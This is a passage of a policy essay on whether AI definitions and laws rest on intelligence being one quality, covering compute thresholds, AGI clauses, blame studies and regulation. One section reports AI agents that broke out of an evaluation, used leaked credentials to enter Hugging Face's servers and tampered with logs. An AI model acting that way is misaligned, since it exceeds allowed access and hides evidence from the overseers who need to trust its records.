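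Applying that phrase means adding up very different jobs. Suppose a system outperformed people in jobs that account for 60% of all wages but only 40% of working hours, because it was better at well-paid office work than at cleaning or nursing. It would pass if the board measured value by wages, but not if it counted hours. If one quality lay behind all work, this choice would rarely matter, since a system would soon outperform people at everything or at very little. Without that assumption, the companies would have had to agree in advance on how much each job counts. The leaked definition that refers to $100 billion in profit avoids the problem, because accountants can count profit, and a company could earn it from one narrow product.

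In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, but they announced no test for the panel to use. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

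The companies removed the link between AGI and the revenue payments in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology achieves. When OpenAI said that September that AGI might have arrived with Astra, the payments no longer depended on whether it had. The companies could replace a judgment about intelligence with an end date and a cap on the total because the clause was about how to divide the profits.

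### "Whoever wins superintelligence wins"

President Trump's speech to the United Nations on September 22, 2026, relies on the single-quality view more than any of these texts but gives no definition. He announced that the US government would call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He also said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, warns that news transcripts differ in places, but Roll Call and Fox News both report the remark about winning.

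The idea of an AI race assumes an end point, or at least a single measure of progress. If intelligence is many abilities, a country can lead in language models while it trails in robotics or in getting hospitals and factories to use AI, and it may never reach a point at which it has won. Trump's remark also includes the claim about power, that whoever wins in the technology wins everything else. In the same speech he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Someone who dropped the single-quality view could still oppose international control, but would need to say which advantages the United States might lose by accepting it.

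The order that followed hardly depends on the view. Trump signed it on September 29, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Its definition of Super Intelligence, quoted in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, covers whatever an existing law already calls artificial intelligence. That is any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" toward goals that people set, including a program that recommends films.

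The new name leaves existing laws, regulations and contracts unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). That could change, because the order also calls for a proposed legal definition, which Congress would have to pass. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to draft one. Giella was still giving the borrowed definition on December 6.

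Some of the resistance to the name relies more on the single-quality view than the order does. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the term for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", which assumes that there is such a bar. She also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, who doubts that people could control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". That comparison requires intelligence to have a unit and a zero point, as well as a ranking. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, avoided the question by ordering state agencies to keep using the old term.

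### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The main laws on advanced AI don't compare machines with people. They rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training a model. For language models, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text

Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts the next fragment, and in about four more when the computer works out how to adjust it. In models that use only some of their parameters for each fragment, only those count. These are rough figures for four well-known models:

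| Model | Parameters in use | Fragments of text | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3 × 10^24 |

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This is what AI researchers mean by generality, and a model can have it without anything like g. The Act's preamble treats size as evidence of generality. A model with at least a billion parameters should count if it was trained on a large amount of data by predicting parts of that data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a different rule of thumb,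 under which a model counts if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text.

The Act has stricter rules for models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that the model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below that threshold based on other evidence, such as its benchmark results, the tools it can use and how many businesses have signed up for it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start a year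 later.

This part of the Act compares models only with one another, so it doesn't assume that people and machines share a quality. It does assume that it's possible to tell when one model's capabilities, taken together, match another's. Benchmark results mostly support this more modest assumption, because models' abilities tend to rise together. If the abilities of new models began to diverge, the Commission would have to decide which abilities made a model "most advanced".

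California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold ten times higher than Europe's. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and developers can't rebut that classification as they could in Europe. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Llama 3.1 405B would therefore be above the European threshold and below the Californian one, although it is presumably no more dangerous in Europe than in California.

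New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

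### Why lawmakers chose compute, and where it fails

The figure of 10^26 operations became a standard when President Biden used it in an executive order in October 2023. At the time, probably no company had used that much computation to train a model. The order required developers to report models above that threshold to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Compute has practical advantages over any test of ability. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Regulators can check the figure against purchases of chips and electricity. A company can train a very large model to do badly on a test, but it still has to pay for the computing. Universities and small firms can't afford enough computing to fall under the rules. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute is best used as a first filter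 to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that other evidence should determine what their developers have to do.

Scaling laws also give lawmakers some scientific support for using compute as a filter. Among similar models from one company, those trained with more compute usually do better on most benchmarks. If the pluralists are right, this could mean that a larger training run produces more separate skills. Compute would then still be a reasonable filter, although it wouldn't show which skills a particular model had. AI laws that use compute this way therefore depend only partly on the single-quality view.

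The relation between compute and capability is looser between models from different companies or years. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, but Chinchilla scored about 67% on a benchmark of general knowledge and Gopher 60%. DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to build R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. Compute, like loss, is also a poor guide to whether GPT-4.5 or o3 is more capable. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model at release, but o3 had the higher capability score.

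As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold corresponds to greater ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, and a few weeks later it would fall below the European threshold too. Companies also keep spending more on larger training runs, so models that are no longer exceptional will exceed the same threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates every year from 2027. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

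Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, varied enormously with its reasoning effort and the software around it, with no change to its training. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation and passes on some of the large model's skill at a fraction of the cost. New York's legislators anticipated this, and their 2025 version covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million.

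Specialized models are the hardest to cover with a single compute threshold. California's law doesn't cover ESM3, a model that designs proteins, because it took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold, and isn't broadly adaptable. Biden's order, whose drafters had a particular danger in mind, set a separate limit of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. When Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he wrote that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous as large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold as the bill he vetoed.

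### Rules for particular uses and dangers

Much of the EU's AI Act regulates systems by how people use them, regardless of how capable they are. It classifies systems as high-risk if people use them for certain purposes, such as choosing whom to hire, grading students, deciding who gets a loan or assessing evidence in a criminal case. A small program that ranks job applications falls into this category, and so does the most capable language model if an employer uses it for the same task. The Act makes an exception for some minor tasks, such as sorting incoming documents, because they have little effect on the final decision. None of these rules depend on the view that intelligence is a single quality. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to sixteen months.

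Under the compute-based laws, the amount of compute determines which developers must look for particular dangers, which they do by testing models for specific abilities. SB 53 requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It lists ways a model might contribute, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The EU's 2025 code of practice for advanced models names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

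AI companies set their own thresholds of this kind before any law required them to. Anthropic, for example, has a lower threshold for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had still not crossed the higher one.

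Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic based its decision on what the model could do in biology. It could have relied on the index score instead if it believed that one level of intelligence determined everything a model could do. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His doubt would apply whether or not intelligence is one quality, since a single ability can jump too.

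The two names also mark different levels of access to the same capability. According to Anthropic's announcement, anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that apply for it.

Thresholds for AI that improves itself are closer to the single-quality view. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks this danger and two others: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. Testers can measure an AI's skill at AI research as a separate ability, but people worry about that skill mainly because they expect it to improve all its other abilities, which is more likely if those abilities have a common source.

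| Instrument | Trigger | Dependence on the single-quality view |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Strong |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Matching people across a broad range of tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | Strong for the first, little for the second |
| OpenAI–Microsoft contract, 2025 terms | Experts verify AGI | Strong (dates replaced it for revenue payments in 2026) |
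| Trump's UN speech | None, but assumes a race with one winner | Strong |
| Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" | Anything the law already calls AI | Almost none |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 operations | Partial |
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Partial |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Partial |
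| New York and Illinois laws | Large frontier developers | Partial |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | What people use the system for | Little |
| Anthropic's weapons thresholds | Ability to help with a particular kind of weapon | Little |

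## Does the assumption distort AI policy?

Some critics think the harm from the single-quality view goes beyond vague definitions in a few bills. Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology makes the fullest case. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published that December in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". He first made this argument in a May 2024 white paper, according to the Internet Governance Project's *did agi write this paper* (2024), so events since then are a fair test of it.

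Mueller believes that much of the urgency about governing AI comes from the fear that AGI will wipe out humanity, and that this fear depends on three linked fallacies. Limitless generality is the idea that a machine could have an unlimited, all-purpose intelligence like a person's. Anthropomorphism means attributing human-like goals, desires and an urge to survive to machines. Omnipotence is the idea that a machine can do whatever it likes in the physical world if it calculates well enough. The usual extinction story depends on all three, because the machine has to be able to work out how to take over, want to do it, and succeed.

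He also sees two harms to policy. People who imagine AI as a being with its own will may excuse the humans who build, sell and use it, and those who imagine it as one thing may look for one set of rules to cover applications that have little in common.

### Mueller's premises after the events of 2026

The argument about generality has weakened the most. Since 2024, language models have become good at unfamiliar games, research mathematics and finding software flaws, though agents tested on open-ended research still did badly. Regulators may also need to pay attention to a model long before it can do everything.

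The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is the best test case for claims about anthropomorphism. As Sinha describes it, AI agents got past the barriers around an evaluation, collected leaked credentials, used them to enter the company's servers and tampered with the logs. Sinha objects to news reports that called this "rogue agency". Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra go further in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) and call the idea of rogue AI contradictory. They argue that it requires a machine with general intelligence to carry out a command literally, however absurd the results, when a truly general intelligence would question the command. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions began and can't detect when the story stops making sense.

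Mueller, Archer and Suhendra may well be right that the agents didn't want anything in the human sense. The agents were trying to get a high score on a test that people had set. But a chess program defends its king without fearing death, and the lack of fear doesn't make it easier to beat. The contradiction also disappears if "general intelligence" excludes good judgment about goals, as Legg and Hutter's definition does. Whether or not anyone calls it rogue, a system that is very good at getting into computers and can't tell when to stop is roughly what safety researchers worry about.

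The same attack is evidence against omnipotence, because the agents needed leaked credentials and poor barriers. It also shows that a machine needs little power to cause trouble. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, so in April 2026 the company released it only to a vetted group of defenders. That was a sensible precaution against misuse of one dangerous ability, and it didn't depend on believing that the model was all-powerful or had plans of its own. Mueller refutes an extreme belief in each of the three cases, but a milder belief is enough to justify some regulation.

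His two harms are easier to find in speeches than in laws. The Sanders–Casar bill relies heavily on the single-quality view, yet it still holds people responsible, with prison as a possible penalty. Officials also don't always treat AI as one thing. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues (2026) read the reports of the 18 US state AI committees that had published any, and found that the committees mostly discussed AI sector by sector, in fields such as health, education and farming.

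A 2023 paper from Chatham House, a policy institute in London, contains a better example of the second harm. One national strategy proposed requiring "AI-based solutions" in other publicly funded strategic investments. Under such a rule, an irrigation project could win funding over a better one because it included a chatbot.

### Exam scores and jobs

Critics also say that people mistake a machine's exam results for fitness to do a job. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. A person with that score can almost certainly find and check a precedent, and knows that inventing one could end a career. The same score doesn't show that a language model has either the skill or the knowledge.

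Even the top-10% ranking was doubtful. Eric Martínez pointed out in 2024 that it relied on results from February, when many of the people taking the exam have already failed it in July. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile overall among first-time test-takers and the 42nd on the essays, which are the part most like a lawyer's work. Among people who passed, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

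Courts soon saw the difference between legal exams and legal work. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up.

Medicine offers more systematic evidence. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they normally would. People often left out important details or missed the right answer when a model gave it. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may prompt users with better questions, but a written test of medical knowledge wouldn't show whether they do.

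Scores can still help an employer choose between models. In Zhu's data, a model's average on other tests was a good guide to its results on benchmarks that imitate professional work. But scores don't show whether the best model is good enough to replace a person, or what will happen when staff and customers start using it.

The assumption does distort much of the publicity about AI, but it's hard to find a law that lets a machine practice a profession because it passed the exam. American regulators have sometimes insisted on the difference between passing an exam and doing the job. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", alleging that the company had never tested whether its program performed as well as a human lawyer.

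### A race for one prize

Treating intelligence as a single quality could encourage governments to sacrifice safety for speed. If superintelligence is a single threshold, a country that crosses it a month early might gain a permanent advantage, so any rule that delays it by a month looks reckless. A month's lead matters much less if AI is a collection of abilities that rivals soon copy, because the advantage lasts only about a month.

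Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions it depends on: that a lead will last, that regulation slows companies down a great deal, and that a country without safeguards ends up more secure. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can encourage investment, much as environmental standards helped to create a market for electric cars. On the third, he expects deregulation to spread dangerous tools to a country's enemies as well as its own companies.

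Officials and companies use the argument. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The same year, OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said that America would lose the race to China without the ban.

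But Congress rejected that ban, so the argument doesn't always succeed. It can also lead to more regulation, such as American controls on exporting advanced chips. And governments don't need a theory of intelligence to race each other. Vance was talking about an industry, and the United States and the Soviet Union competed over missiles and moon landings without a comparable theory about rockets.

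Abiri's evidence that leads don't last also has a gap, because it comes from a time when people did most of the research. A lead might last longer if the leader's AI took over that work and kept getting faster at it, which could happen whether or not intelligence is one quality. Abiri takes AGI seriously, and his strongest reason for wanting regulation is that he thinks a race without rules would end with countries deploying AGI they can't control. Taking AGI seriously can therefore lead people to demand safeguards as well as to abolish them.

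### Does human-like language shift the blame?

Psychologists can test Mueller's worry about responsibility. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave 101 people a story about a video company whose AI showed violent clips to a three-year-old. Some of them read about "the AI" or "the algorithm". The others read about Tony, an AI that could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Everyone then divided the responsibility among the AI and the people involved. The nameless AI got 6% and Tony got 10%, while the company's share fell from 29% to 23%.

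That is only weak evidence of the scapegoating critics fear. The differences were only just statistically significant on one-sided tests, which count a change only in the predicted direction, and wouldn't have been on the more usual two-sided tests. The shares of blame also had to add up to 100%, so giving the machine more meant giving someone else less. In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party's fault separately on a seven-point scale. An AI with a name, a dog and a favorite film again drew more blame. But the company's rating rose slightly, from 5.6 to 6.0, a difference that could be due to chance, so people may blame the machine as well as the company.

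Human-like language can even lead people to assign more responsibility to developers. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) took the inspiration for *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* from a portrait that Christie's auctioned for $432,500 in 2018. A French art collective had selected, printed and sold it, apparently using lightly adapted code by a 19-year-old programmer, who got none of the money. Christie's nevertheless said the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". In the experiment, some people read about an artist who used AI as a tool and others about an AI artist. Those who read about an AI artist gave less responsibility to the human artist and more to the AI and the technologist who had developed it.

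These are ordinary people's reactions to short stories. The New York judge who dealt with ChatGPT's invented cases fined the lawyers, and a machine can't pay a fine or go to prison. The charge is more plausible for public opinion, where a company might benefit if people see a break-in as something its AI did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some independence, but toward goals and under conditions that people set. That seems a good compromise, since officials who use the term can investigate what the software did and still keep track of who switched it on.

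### How much does wording matter?

Arguments about distortion usually assume that the words people hear change what they believe and support. The most direct test of this is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers edited published articles on language models or recommendation systems into two versions. In one version, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages.

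The wording made little difference. With both technologies combined, the results favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including views on who is responsible for harm and whether humans might lose control. The remaining measure was inconclusive. Another 97 people, who read articles about catastrophic dangers, came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether users or developers are responsible hardly changed. A text's claims seem to matter more than whether it describes the machine in human terms. Hou and colleagues caution that they tested only a single reading session and that years of exposure might have a larger effect.

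The name of a technology may matter more than the verbs used to describe it. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) found that labels for software that makes or supports decisions affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. A government that renames AI "super intelligence" might therefore change some expectations of it, though the experiment did not test policy choices.

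A related worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which worried people more than catastrophe did throughout. The only hint of distraction was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference didn't appear in the third, larger experiment.

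Talk of extinction could still distract institutions, even if it doesn't distract individuals. Freire and colleagues note that the experiments don't settle whether it affects political agendas, funding or what regulators pay attention to. Sinha thinks safety concerns "completely hijacked" the debate in September 2026, although a break-in and a researcher's public resignation had given people real events to discuss. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) covers a longer period and finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems hasn't fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction.

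The state committees' reports are even stronger evidence against it, at least for the officials the committees represent. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, 61% of the 18 reports discussed discrimination or toxic content, and none discussed AI pursuing goals of its own. Only about three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. The reports also gave more attention to AI's benefits than to risks of any kind.

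O’Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* instead accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. If the public believed this, it should be willing to leave matters to them, but a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters shows little sign of that. In the poll, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 62% preferred safety standards led by government, while 24% preferred standards led by companies. The 82% is probably too high, because the institute campaigns for AI safety rules and people tend to agree with statements in polls.

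The poll is less useful for measuring the effect of wording. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, but the questions were about different policies. Two questions described a ban on local data centers in identical words, but support for the ban fell from 57% to 38% because the second question offered a more appealing alternative, data centers with AI rules instead of data centers without them.

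There is even less evidence about officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for regulation grew between 2022 and 2023, but ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so officials may have been reacting to the technology itself. None of these studies tested the single-quality view directly, for instance by telling some officials that a model is "more intelligent than a person" and telling others which twenty tasks it does better. So far, then, the claim that the view causes bad policy is mostly conjecture.

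### Rules for the model itself

Mueller's second harm suggests that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. The best argument for regulating models doesn't assume that intelligence has an essence. Suppose 10,000 companies build products on one model, and the model can help people write malicious software, imitate voices and plan a biological attack. Testing the model for all three dangers before release would take three checks, while inspecting every product would take 30,000 and would miss anyone who used the model directly.

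The developer is also the only party that can change the training or protect the model from theft. When Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, it weakened the hacking ability of every copy that anyone later downloaded. Governments already regulate some materials this way. Ammonium nitrate is both a fertilizer and an ingredient of explosives, and the rules for selling and storing it don't assume that farming and bombing have anything deeper in common.

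Rules of this kind assume only that one model has many abilities. If those abilities also rise together, a high score in programming is a useful warning to test for the others, but each dangerous ability still needs its own test.

Rules for models can't address every danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor have argued with the example of persuasive emails. A model asked to write one can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the text may be the same for both, but a bank can notice that the email leads to a fake login page. Dangers that depend on the setting need rules for that setting. A government can have these as well as rules for models, and Europe's AI Act already includes both.

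### Advice that underrated the machines

Policymakers can also underestimate AI, although warnings about distortion nearly always concern exaggeration. In its 2023 paper, Chatham House told them that AI "is not actually intelligent", that it had imitated only "narrow facets of human intelligence in certain narrow tasks", and that for some applications it could remain ineffectual for many years. As evidence, the paper noted that language models could write a passable high school essay but made unpredictable errors, and that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on self-driving cars without deploying them at scale.

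Both examples soon looked dated. By 2025 the self-driving car company Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, and by late 2026 language models were solving research problems in mathematics. The paper acknowledged that breakthroughs might be "right around the corner" and that nobody could predict when or where. But it presented the shortcomings as inherent limits, so a reader in government would reasonably have concluded that preparing for much more capable models could wait.

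Much of Chatham House's other advice has lasted better, probably because it doesn't depend on how capable the machines are. The institute pointed out that the time a fraud-detection program saves is in no way comparable to the harm of a false accusation, and that officials often try untested systems on people with little political influence, such as welfare claimants. It also said that an AI system can't be held accountable in the way a person can.

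The paper also recommended giving AI's failures more weight than its successes. This is good advice for a hospital thinking of buying a system, because the system's failures will hurt patients, but it is bad advice for a government worried about misuse, which does damage when the AI succeeds at what it is asked to do.

### A triage tool and a model that finds software flaws

A hospital program that decides how urgently arriving patients need care, and is right 95% of the time, would misjudge about 50 of every 1,000 patients, which may be far too many. If a criminal used a general model to break into computers and only 5% of attempts succeeded, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The hospital program may therefore be too unreliable to use even though it succeeds 19 times as often as the general model, which may be too dangerous to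 release.

The single-quality view is mostly unhelpful for the triage tool. It encourages the hospital to choose the model with the best overall score, and regulators to ignore simple programs because they aren't intelligent. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such program, which American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost to estimate how sick they were. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program passed over many Black patients who needed help. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from about 18% to 47%. A pluralist would rightly test the tool with the hospital's own patients and nurses. The EU's AI Act also treats emergency triage software as high-risk, regardless of how intelligent it is.

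The flaw-finding model is a harder case for a pluralist who considers only a product's purpose. Its developer may sell it as a programming assistant, and a regulator who thinks of hacking as a separate skill might not test for it. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after Moonshot tried to limit that skill. Someone who believed in a single quality would have expected something like this, as would a pluralist who had looked at how closely models' abilities are correlated.

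Both views could support releasing the model to people who repair software before everyone else. They would differ more about what to do before the next release. Someone who believes intelligence is one quality would expect the next model to be better at biology too, and would prepare biology tests now. A strict pluralist might wait for some sign that the model's biology skills are improving. Since abilities have mostly risen together so far, and testing takes little effort compared with the harm of missing a dangerous model, preparing the tests is the better choice even for someone who thinks the one-quality theory is wrong.
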